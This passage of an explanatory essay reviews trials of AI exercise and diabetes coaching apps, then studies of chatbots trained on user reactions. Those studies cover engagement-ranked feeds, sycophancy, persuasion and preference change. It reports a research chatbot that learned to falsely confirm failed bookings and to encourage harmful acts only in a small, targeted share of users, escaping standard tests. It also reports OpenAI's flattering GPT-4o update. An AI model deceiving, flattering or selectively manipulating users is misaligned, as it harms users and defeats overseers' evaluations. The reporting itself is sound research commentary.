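| Learning against fixed | +135 | −25 to 295 |

None was statistically significant. The trial was designed to detect a difference of 200 steps, so it could easily have missed a true advantage of 147. In the first month, the learning group also walked significantly more than the random and fixed groups, by 218 and 238 steps. The software probably did get people walking a little more, but the abstract makes the evidence look stronger than it is by listing the 210-step result under the planned analyses. The true uncertainty may also be larger than these intervals show, because the software used each person's results to choose prompts for the others, while the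 standard calculation treats people as independent.

In PEARL, the fixed group received prompts tailored to their survey answers, which worked no better than prompts chosen at random. Many of the group's prompts were about opportunities for exercise nearby, the kind users rated worst, and some of these wrongly assumed that there were pavements or stairs. Vitality did announce that "personalisation works" after a trial of its AI step targets, but that trial had no control group.

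Personalisation may not explain the learning group's gain either. The software sent more afternoon prompts and more prompts about people's ability to exercise than random selection did, and those prompts may work better for most people. To find out, the researchers would have needed a fifth group in which everyone got whichever prompt worked best on average.

The paper is also unclear about how often the software chose at random. Lee and colleagues set a value called ε at 0.7 or 0.8 and define it as the chance of a random choice, but they also write that a lower ε means more exploration. That is true only if ε is the chance of following the software's best estimate. The second reading is more plausible. Under the first, about three-quarters of the prompts would have been random, and each of the others would have had to add some 870 steps to produce the first month's advantage over the random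 group.

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gave two starting averages for the same people, 5,618 steps in the text and about 7,200 in a table. The final version gives 5,618 throughout, and arithmetic supports that figure. The old table reported a mean of 7,248 steps and a standard deviation of 3,064 for the controls. If everyone in a group averages under 8,000 steps and the group's mean is 7,248, the standard deviation can't be above about 2,300. The old figures therefore probably included people whom the researchers later excluded.

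In the exit survey, 78% of the learning group who answered said they would recommend the prompts to friends or family, compared with 74% of the random group and 49% of the controls, who had never received any.

The software's gain of 210 steps is about two minutes of walking. If the link between steps and survival were entirely causal, the extra walking would lower the risk of death by a little under 3% for as long as people kept it up. The researchers measured no health outcomes. Follow-up ended when the prompts did, so PEARL, unlike some of the payment trials, can't show whether the extra walking lasted.

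### People left out after randomisation

The PEARL analysis covers 7,711 of the 13,463 people randomised, which is 57%, although the paper reports 68%. Of the rest, 1,522 withdrew and 1,511 did not have the required minimum of seven days with 500 or more steps in every month. The remaining 2,700 or so apparently failed the entry rules when the researchers checked their records, for example because they had averaged more than 8,000 steps before the study.

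Excluding people for what they did after the study began can bias the comparison, because the prompts may have affected what they did, whereas excluding them for what they did beforehand doesn't. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and one group gets prompts that have no effect on walking. In each group 80 people walk 6,000 steps a day and 20 walk 4,000, so both groups average 5,600. The prompts annoy ten of the less active people, who take off their trackers and drop out of the data. The remaining 90 average 5,778, so the prompts appear to have added 178 steps a day, which is nearly as large as PEARL's result in the second month.

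In the real trial, people who received no prompts were the most likely to withdraw, perhaps because they had volunteered for a study and then heard nothing. About 13.5% of these controls withdrew, compared with 10.6% of the other groups combined. The analysis included 55% of the controls and 59% of the learning group. The withdrawals made the software look better than it was if the controls who left were keen walkers hoping for help, and worse if they were losing interest in exercise.

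The difference in dropout numbers is too small to explain the whole result. With equal retention, the analysis would have included about 122 more controls, or 6% of the group. To account for a gap of 210 steps, those 122 people would have had to increase their walking by over 3,000 steps a day more than the other controls did. But different kinds of people could have left each group even if the numbers had matched, and that is harder to rule out. Lee and colleagues found that the data weren't missing purely by chance, and they describe their analysis as modified intention-to-treat.

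### Earlier tests

DIAMANTE tested similar software on people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 168 people over 24 weeks. One group received only a weekly question about mood. The other two also received daily texts, chosen at random for one group and by the learning software for the other. The software used Thompson sampling, which explores an option more when the estimate of its effect is uncertain, instead of exploring at a fixed rate.

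The paper reports that daily steps rose by 19% in the learning group. Its statistical model gives these averages:

| Group | Steps at start | Steps after 24 weeks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood question only | 3,480 | 3,616 | 136 |
| Random texts | 3,698 | 3,757 | 59 |
| Learning software | 3,197 | 3,803 | 606 |

The learning group gained far more, but it also started lowest, and by the end it was only 46 steps ahead of the group with random texts. The starting gap could be due to chance, and much of the gain may have been catching up. The random system sent no motivational text on 24% of days, compared with 9% for the learning software, so the benefit might come from sending more texts rather than better ones. Participants' own phones counted the steps, and the researchers excluded people with fewer than 28 days of data.

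REINFORCE used a reward more closely linked to health. According to Lee and colleagues' preprint, the trial tested daily texts on 60 people with diabetes for six months and measured the share of pills they took. A pill can lower blood sugar whatever the patient thinks of the text, but taking more of the pills is still only a surrogate for better health.

The largest study took place within Singapore's national step challenge, where people already earned vouchers for exercise. *Co-Pilot for Health* (Chiam, Lim and colleagues, 2024) compared 84,764 people who received prompts for 12 weeks with a similar number of matched controls. The system ranked prompts partly by which ones people had opened or rated as useful. The researchers worked for CueZen, the company that built the system.

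People who received prompts recorded 3,829 steps a day, compared with 3,747 for the controls, a difference of 2.2%. The abstract reports a difference of 6.17% alongside the figure of 84,764 people, but the 6.17% comes from a subgroup in which only 7,436 people received prompts.

Even the 2.2% may not be extra walking. Participants had to open the app to upload their steps, so a prompt could raise someone's recorded steps by getting them to open it, even if they walked no more than usual. Chiam and colleagues also describe a "dose response", in which people who opened no prompts averaged 2,491 steps a day in the last week, and people who opened three or more averaged 4,445. But active people who like the app probably open more prompts, so selection may explain most of this gap.

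### An app against human coaches

One trial compared learning software with human coaches and measured weight and blood sugar. Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, enrolled 368 overweight American adults with prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the level for diabetes). They referred half to a year-long remote programme with a human coach and half to an app called Sweetch.

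The app came with a wireless scale and involved no human coaching. According to the trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024), the app uses information such as a person's location, calendar, sleep and activity to choose notifications, then adjusts later ones according to whether the person acts on them.

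Participants could succeed in any of three ways after a year:

- losing at least 5% of their weight
- losing at least 4% and averaging 150 minutes of activity a week
- lowering their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous two to three months, by at least 0.2 percentage points

Anyone whose HbA1c reached the diabetic range counted as a failure. Staff measured weight and blood sugar at clinic or home visits, and a separate wrist monitor recorded activity. These results are much harder to inflate than a step count from the app itself.

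In the app group, 58 of 183 people succeeded (31.7%), compared with 59 of 185 in the coached group (31.9%). The researchers concluded that the app was "noninferior". A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an established one. Researchers must decide in advance how much worse is acceptable, a limit called the margin. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference and check whether its unfavourable end stays within the margin.

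Here the margin was 15 percentage points. The app's success rate was 0.2 points lower, and the one-sided 95% interval extended to 8.2 points lower, so the app passed. This doesn't show that the two programmes were equally good. If the app's true rate were 8 points lower, about a quarter of the people who succeeded with a coach would not have succeeded with the app.

A margin of 15 points is generous when only 32% of the coached group succeeded, because an app with a success rate of 17%, barely half as high, would have been just about acceptable. Abusamaan and colleagues expected 30% to 40% to succeed, but they assumed 50% when calculating the sample size because that requires the largest sample. The margin stayed at 15 points, which is less than a third of 50% but nearly half of 32%.

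The trial also had no untreated group. If 10% of people would have met the target without any programme, the coaches and the app each added about 22 points, but if 30% would have, each added only about 2 points and was nearly useless. The trial's results are consistent with either case. If the untreated rate was above about 24%, the interval includes the possibility that the app had no effect.

An untreated rate that high is possible because a fall of 0.2 in HbA1c is small. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care*, a review, describes Alive-PD, an earlier trial of an automated programme for people with prediabetes. Over six months, average HbA1c fell by 0.26 points with the programme and by 0.18 with usual care. If individual changes with usual care were spread evenly around their average, nearly half of those people would have passed the Sweetch trial's blood sugar test.

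Other studies give good evidence that human coaching can prevent diabetes. Abusamaan and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 16 studies in which lifestyle programmes cut new cases by 41% compared with usual care. But this supports the app only if the coached programmes in this trial worked about as well as those in the analysis, and 17% of the people referred to them never started.

In an ordinary trial, counting people who don't take part is cautious because they make the programme's effect look smaller. In a non-inferiority trial, which compares two programmes, people who ignore either one tend to have similar results, so counting them makes the programmes look more alike and helps the new one pass. Mathioudakis and colleagues report that their other analyses gave consistent results. Counting everyone is also the right approach for a doctor deciding where to refer patients.

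The app was easier to start, and 93% of people referred to it did so, compared with 83% for the coached programmes. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) reports that 64% completed the app programme and 50% the coached one. But under the protocol, completing the coached programme meant attending at least eight sessions, while completing the app programme meant using the app in at least eight different weeks. The extra participation didn't lead to more successes.

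Few other trials can provide the missing evidence. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review of 11 studies, found only one randomised trial, the one discussed here.

### Coaches that hold a conversation

PEARL and DIAMANTE chose from messages written in advance. With a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Joan could instead discuss why she missed her walk and get help planning another. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Genç and colleagues (2026) tested a coach built on such a model, called Beebo, in an exercise app. They randomly assigned 54 people to the full app or to a version with the same goals, plans and activity tracking but no language model.

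After four weeks, both groups were more active than before, and twice as many people met the recommended 150 minutes a week. The group with Beebo showed no clear advantage, but the study was too small to rule one out, and Jörke and colleagues hadn't designed it to. It also had no group without an app, so the improvement might have come from joining a study.

People with Beebo did report more enjoyment of exercise and a stronger belief that their activity was good for them. Jörke told the university's news service that the model added "a change in mindset" (Stanford, 2026). Some users said Beebo had helped them see that gardening or moving around the kitchen counted as exercise. That may encourage people who think they have failed, but it could also lead users to report more exercise without doing more, as may have happened with the questionnaire at BJ's.

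The researchers suggest that a better mindset could lead to more activity later, but a four-week study can't test that. People with Beebo also spent more than five times as long in the app, so a developer who used app time as the reward would have judged the coach a great success.

Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial over six months, reported in *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual*. They assigned 280 young adults to exercise alone, with a human partner, or with one of two AI partners, one that looked human and one that looked like a cyborg. They predicted that people with any partner would increase their steps more than people exercising alone.

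The abstract is mainly about relationships. Human partners felt more present, while the AI partners gave steadier encouragement. *Large language models for promoting physical activity* (Silacci, Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a later review with the same lead author, reports the step results. Overall, having a partner didn't increase activity compared with exercising alone, and people with a human partner walked more than those with the cyborg. But 54% of participants dropped out, so both results are uncertain.

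| Study | What the software tried to improve | What researchers measured | Length | Was health tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | Steps in the next 24 hours | Daily steps | 2 months | No |
| DIAMANTE | Steps in the coming day | Daily steps | 24 weeks | No |
| REINFORCE | Pills taken | Pills taken | 6 months | Not as the main outcome |
| Singapore | Relevance of prompts, partly from openings and ratings | Steps and active minutes | 12 weeks | No |
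| Sweetch | Response to notifications | Weight, HbA1c and activity | 12 months | Yes, by surrogates |
| Bloom | No numerical reward; the coach followed a counselling programme | Activity and beliefs | 4 weeks | No |
| AI exercise partners | No numerical reward; the partner gave encouragement | Steps and relationship with partner | 6 months | No |

A smaller study, of 66 adults, had a better result. According to Silacci and colleagues' review, a chatbot that used humour raised step counts compared with both a chatbot without humour and no chatbot. The chatbot without humour made no difference. Only three of the review's 13 studies of language models and exercise measured activity objectively.

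Evidence on older kinds of AI is also thin. Harrison, Kirby and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 randomised trials in *The role of Artificial Intelligence in interventions to reduce physical inactivity*. The trials had 3,282 participants, a quarter as many as in PEARL. The reviewers found some evidence that AI assistance raised step counts but little that it increased physical activity in general, and they judged 12 of the 17 trials at high risk of bias. Their main search ended in January 2025, and none of the trials used a large language model.

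## Chatbots and feeds trained on users' reactions

PEARL's reward was a step count, which at least recorded something Joan did away from her screen. Many social media feeds and chatbots learn from her reaction to the software itself, such as whether she clicks on a post, gives an answer a thumbs-up or comes back the next day. The learning loop can be much the same as PEARL's, but a message can persuade her to give a higher rating, while it can raise her step count only by changing what she does.

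A developer who trains software on users' reactions hopes they will improve because the software serves people better, but they can also improve because the mix of users changes. An insurer's average claim falls in the same way when active members replace inactive ones. If a chatbot starts praising everybody and the users who dislike this leave, its average rating rises even though nobody is getting better answers.

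The remaining possibility is that the software leads its users to want what it provides or to believe what it tells them. Their ratings then rise because their standards have changed.

### Picking the best score also picks error

A user's rating of a reply has two parts:

rating = benefit to the user + error

The error is anything that changes a user's rating other than how much the reply helped, such as flattery, a confident tone that hides a mistake, or the user's mood that day. Suppose Joan asks a chatbot whether she was right to walk out of her brother's birthday dinner. The software drafts four replies and predicts how she would rate each one. In real life nobody could fill in the middle two columns.

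| Draft reply | Benefit | Error | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests how to apologise | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| Asks how her brother might see it | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Gives general tips on family rows | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Tells her she did nothing wrong | 4 | +3 | 7 |

The errors add up to zero, so the average rating, 5.5, is also the average benefit. But software that picks the highest-rated draft will send the last one, whose rating overstates its benefit by 3 points. A draft can get the highest rating because its benefit is high or because its error is high, and usually both contribute.

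Picking the top-scoring draft still often does some good. Suppose benefit and error follow bell curves, vary independently and are equally spread out. The best-rated of 12 drafts will then score, on average, 2.3 standard deviations of benefit above the mean, and half of that advantage will be real. Joan gets a better reply than a random draft, but because of regression to the mean again, it is only half as much better as the rating suggests.

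The trouble starts when the most pleasing replies tend to be the least helpful. Picking the top score then lowers the average benefit if:

strength of the negative correlation × spread of error > spread of benefit

If errors are twice as spread out as benefits and the correlation between them is −0.6, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 1. Picking the highest-rated of 12 drafts would then raise the rating by 2.6 standard deviations of benefit but lower the benefit by 0.2. With a correlation of −0.4, the left side would be 0.8, and picking the highest-rated draft would still increase the benefit. So whether training on people's reactions is good for them depends on how spread out the errors in those reactions are relative to the benefits, and on how the two are correlated. Researchers have to measure both.

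### A feed ranked by engagement

In early 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked the tweets in its main feed by predicting how each user would react to them. It predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether users wanted the tweets they were shown under this ranking.

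The researchers recruited 806 American users that February, and each installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown the user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked ranked political tweets less than recent ones, by 0.18. If the answers followed a bell curve, people would rate a random ranked political tweet above a random recent one about 45 times in 100. The ranked political tweets expressed far more anger (0.75 standard deviations), and the ranked tweets as a whole left people feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17). Experiments inside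 Twitter had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so a company that measured only time spent would have missed these effects.

Because each participant judged both sets of tweets, differences between people can't explain the gap. But the audit covers only one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues also cite experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps. Milli and colleagues didn't check whether the tweets were true, so the audit can't show whether ranking by engagement made the feed less accurate.

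Asking people what they want to see is a better measure than time spent, but still a surrogate. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by people's stated preferences, the feed showed less anger and hostility. Most of the fall in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed trained on such answers might please people partly by showing them less disagreement.

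### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

Twitter's ranking could only choose among posts that people had written, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so training can produce ones that nobody planned. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on this, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model, talk to simulated users played by other language models. After each round, they trained it towards the conversations with the best feedback and away from those with the worst.

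In one setting, simulated users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking system returned an error that only the chatbot could see. The users disliked hearing about errors, and within a few rounds of training the chatbot was telling them that the booking had gone through. In another setting, the chatbot learned to encourage users who confided a wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, because they gave good feedback when it did.

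The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement and the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot could read a short description of each user, and it learned to encourage the 2% while still giving everyone else sound advice. A tester who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from the 2% (0.98^50). Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

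One remedy used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot then stopped lying about its success but began to talk people out of travelling. Another remedy, mixing in ordinary safety training, improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users and wrote the susceptibility into the simulation. Their results show what this kind of training does if some people reward bad advice and the software can identify them, but not how many such people exist. The model was very small by current standards, although larger ones, up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

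### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Half a year later, a real chatbot went wrong in a milder way. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened. (Sycophancy is the researchers' word for a chatbot's habit of flattering people or agreeing with them too readily.)

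OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

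Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, a randomised trial in which a small share of users get the new version. It tracked thumbs-ups, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage, and the results were good. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no formal test for flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the user data, and later described this as "the wrong call".

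Randomisation couldn't have prevented the mistake, because the A/B test measured much the same thing as the new reward. The test could show that users liked the update, but not whether it was good for them. An insurer would have the same problem if it ran a randomised trial of a scheme that awards points for steps, and measured only the points people earned.

This is OpenAI's account of its own error, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal because several changes happened together. In its first statement, quoted on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company has since promised to test for flattery before each release and to hold back a model whose behaviour worries its testers even when the A/B results look good.

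### Trials of flattering chatbots

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how flattery affects people in three randomised experiments on 2,405 Americans. It also showed that ordinary chatbots flatter. The researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them on average.

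In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that either took their side or didn't. They then answered questions on seven-point scales.

| Answer after the conversation | Effect of the flattering version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willing to make amends | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
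| Quality of the replies | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Likely to use it again | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

A developer would see the last two rows as ratings and return visits, and would conclude that the flattering version was better. But the second row suggests that this version also made people less willing to apologise and patch things up, which is why picking the version with the top score is dangerous.

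It isn't certain that the flattered group's judgement was worse, because nobody established who had been at fault in these 800 quarrels. The other two experiments provide clearer evidence. Participants imagined themselves in disputes that Reddit readers had already decided against them. Flattery moved their opinions away from that verdict, which made their judgement less accurate if the readers were right.

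The size of the effect also depends on what the flattery is compared with. In the live conversations, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Neither chatbot was neutral, and there was no group without a chatbot, so the gap of 1.03 points combines the effect of being flattered with the effect of being criticised.

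*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included both comparisons and ran for longer. The team randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal matter with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical approval might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

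After three weeks, people with the flattering version were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so this result needs repeating. They spent as much time with others as before. They were also nearly as inclined to take a problem to the chatbot as to friends or family, and the gap between the two was 0.37 points narrower than in the neutral group. That gap was the only one of the trial's four main outcomes to differ significantly between the groups. Flattery had no detectable effect on how well people felt others understood them, on their intellectual humility or on how they rated themselves against the average person. The chatbot's style also made no difference to emotional well-being, which agrees with other recent trials of about this length.

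In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. The flattering version was chosen by 54.6%. People who chose it said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Offering users a choice of personality is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. The researchers also cite a 2026 study in which Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, analysed real conversations and found flattery most often in advice about relationships.

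Both teams instructed GPT-4o to flatter, so their trials provide evidence of how flattery affects people, but little evidence of how much the newest models flatter by default.

### Loneliness and dependence

People also worry that a pleasing chatbot will crowd out human company. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, tested this in a four-week trial at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with researchers from OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked.

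People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. This result attracts the most attention, but the researchers didn't randomise how long people talked. They adjusted for loneliness at the start, which doesn't account for later events. For example, a woman whose partner leaves her in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. Fang and colleagues use the word "impacts" in their heading for this finding, but the comparison can't establish that longer use caused these outcomes.

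Comparisons between the randomised groups should be more reliable. People assigned either voice were less dependent on the chatbot and slightly less lonely than people who typed. But the researchers calculated these differences while holding daily use constant, and the voices affected daily use. People typed for an average of 4.4 minutes a day and spoke to the expressive voice for 6.2. If talking for longer does make people lonelier, holding the time constant leaves out that harm and makes the voices look better than they are.

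Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but every group had a chatbot, so the fall could equally be due to the season.

Longer studies haven't settled the question. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of social chatbots twice and links sustained companionship to lower well-being through reduced human contact. But among people who kept using the chatbots, more intense use at the first survey did not clearly predict lower well-being at the second, after adjustment for initial well-being (estimate −0.02, interval −0.13 to 0.09). These users had also chosen to use chatbots, so the study has the same selection problem that the observational analysis at Illinois failed to solve.

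### Changing beliefs with true and false claims

A chatbot that changes someone's mind may leave them better informed. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. The model argued against the theory with some participants and discussed an unrelated subject, such as whether cats are better than dogs, with the others.

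On a scale of 0 to 100, arguing with the chatbot reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chat did in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Belief fell by about a fifth overall. In the first study, belief was no higher two months later. This wasn't only because unconvinced people had dropped out, since the effect was still 12.7 points when the researchers assumed that everyone missing had gone back to their original belief.

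In this study, accuracy rose along with persuasion. A professional fact-checker assessed 128 claims from a sample of the conversations and judged 127 true and one misleading. The chatbot did not significantly reduce belief among participants who had named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, though there were too few of them for a precise estimate. Costello and colleagues have since posted a correction archive for their data, and its description gives the same 20% fall in belief.

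Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. A separate rating by a language model, checked against human fact-checkers, found 81% of 466,769 claims accurate.

One of their methods worked like the birthday-dinner example, but on a large scale. They trained a model to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion, had the chatbot draft 12 or 20 replies at every turn, and sent the one predicted to shift it most. The table compares this method with two other changes.

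| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the most persuasive draft (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on persuasive past conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which made the models 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive. It also made their claims less accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the others.

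The models seem to have persuaded people by making many claims, not necessarily by making false ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make facts up, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. Models that made more claims also got more of them wrong, and the reward didn't discourage these errors because it depended only on the shift in opinion.

The two studies are consistent. Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue against beliefs that were mostly false, so it had plenty of true evidence to use. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned a side regardless of the evidence, then selected for persuasion. Finding out whether a chatbot leaves people better informed therefore requires checking its claims, not just measuring how persuasive it is. There is little doubt now that chatbots can persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more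 persuasive than a group of competitive debaters that included four world champions.

### When the software changes what people want

If a companion chatbot gradually changes how Joan likes to spend her evenings, there is no way to check her new preference as a fact-checker could check whether a new belief is true.

| How Joan spends an evening | Its value to her in January | Its value to her in June |
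|---|---|---|
| With friends | 6 | 3 |
| Talking to the chatbot | 2 | 8 |

In January she sees her friends and rates her evenings 6. In June she talks to the chatbot and rates her evenings 8, so a survey would show that she is more satisfied. Her evenings have gone from 6 to 2 by the preferences she had in January, but from 3 to 8 by those she has in June. We can't use the survey to decide which comparison is right, because her June answers reflect her June preferences.

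Micah Carroll and colleagues analysed this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). The usual mathematical model of an AI system's decisions gives each event one fixed value, R. They replace it with a value, R<sub>θ</sub>, that depends on the person's current preferences, θ, which the system's actions can change. The same event can then have two values, as an evening with the chatbot does for Joan.

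They compared eight natural definitions of what it would mean for a system to serve such a person, and each one either allowed some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. In Joan's case, a system that maximises her satisfaction in June can do better by changing what she likes. One that follows only her January preferences would count any new interest as a loss. If its actions had to be acceptable under both sets of preferences, the system could hardly ever introduce her to anything she didn't already like.

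One reply is that teachers and doctors change people's preferences too. A good teacher can get a bored teenager to love poetry, and a good doctor can get a contented smoker to want to quit. Few people would say either of them has been wronged, even though both might have objected beforehand.

Changing what someone wants isn't harmful in itself, and a rule against it would forbid education. But a person's satisfaction afterwards isn't good evidence that they benefited. Researchers who tested ways to help people quit smoking measured cotinine, and in one trial counted deaths, rather than relying on former smokers to say they were glad. Pupils sit exams that someone other than their teacher may mark. Patients also usually know what their doctor is trying to get them to do, whereas a user can't see that a chatbot has learned to keep them talking. Whether that kind of influence counts as manipulation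 depends on how it works and which definition is used.

### Where the comparison with wellness schemes fails

The history of wellness programmes is a useful guide to selection and poor measures, but a worse guide to how far software might go in exploiting people's weaknesses. At BJ's, staff at every store with the programme had the same modules, and Vitality's members all earned points from the same table. A member who wanted to exploit a weakness in the table had to find it herself. Software trained on users' reactions can learn to exploit weaknesses in the users, including different ones in different people, as it did with the simulated 2%. The evidence from real people is less dramatic so far. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, giving the models personal information made them only 0.4 percentage points more persuasive.

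A chatbot also acts through conversation, so it can affect the answers that an evaluator later collects. A voucher for walking may lead someone to rate the scheme that paid it a little more generously, but a chatbot can give them reasons to think well of its advice. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the flattering version of the chatbot objective or honest. Questionnaires about a chatbot's benefits therefore need more outside checking than the questionnaires at BJ's did.

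Chatbot developers have far more people to randomise, which should make effects easier to detect. Illinois had 4,834 employees to randomise, while OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. With about 340 people in each group, Ibrahim and colleagues could reliably detect differences of around 0.2 standard deviations. A developer who randomised a million users, or one in every 500, could detect a difference of 0.006 standard deviations.

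That precision matters if the harm falls on a few people. Suppose an update lowers well-being by a full standard deviation among 2% of users and doesn't affect the rest. The average falls by 0.02 standard deviations, which a trial of 1,364 people would almost certainly miss and a trial of a million would easily detect. If the other 98% each gained slightly more than 0.02, the average would not fall, and the developer would have to look at the vulnerable users separately to find the harm, however large the trial. The developer would also have to measure well-being. In April 2025 OpenAI had enough users for such a trial, but it tracked reactions that flattery improves.

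## Telling benefit from selection and manipulation

Suppose a company sells an AI coach for people with high blood pressure. The software learns which messages get each user to take their tablets, walk more and eat less salt. The company reports that users' systolic pressure fell by an average of 9 points in six months. An insurer considering the coach needs to know whether it caused that fall, whether the fall did the users any good, and whether the coach's methods were acceptable.

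These questions can have different answers. Suppose the coach falsely tells Ruth, whose readings average 150, that they point to a stroke within weeks. The message frightens her into taking the tablets she had been skipping, and six months later her average is 135. The message probably caused the fall, and the fall is probably good for her, but the message was false.

A randomised trial of the warning would answer the first question, and would help with the second if the researchers measured more than blood pressure. It couldn't settle the third, because a true warning that lowered blood pressure by the same amount would give the same result.

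### Did the coach lower blood pressure?

Some of the 9-point fall would have happened anyway, since people tend to sign up when their readings are unusually high. Suppose the company offers the coach to a random half of a group of volunteers and leaves the rest with their normal care. After six months, blood pressure has fallen by 9 points among people offered the coach and by 7 among the rest, so the coach's effect is 2 points. An insurer that paid for improvement since enrolment, as Medicare does in ACCESS, would pay for all 9 points.

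A trial has to be fairly large to detect 2 points. The usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the answer is 2 × 7.84 × 56.25, or about 882 people in each group. (Adjusting for everyone's starting pressure would reduce this to about 450 if the first and last readings had a correlation of 0.7.)

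If the company planned a trial to detect its own figure of 9 points, the formula would give only 44 people per group. If the true effect is 2 points, that trial would have about a one in ten chance of finding a significant effect. A fall would have to exceed 6 points to be significant, so any significant fall would be at least three times the true effect.

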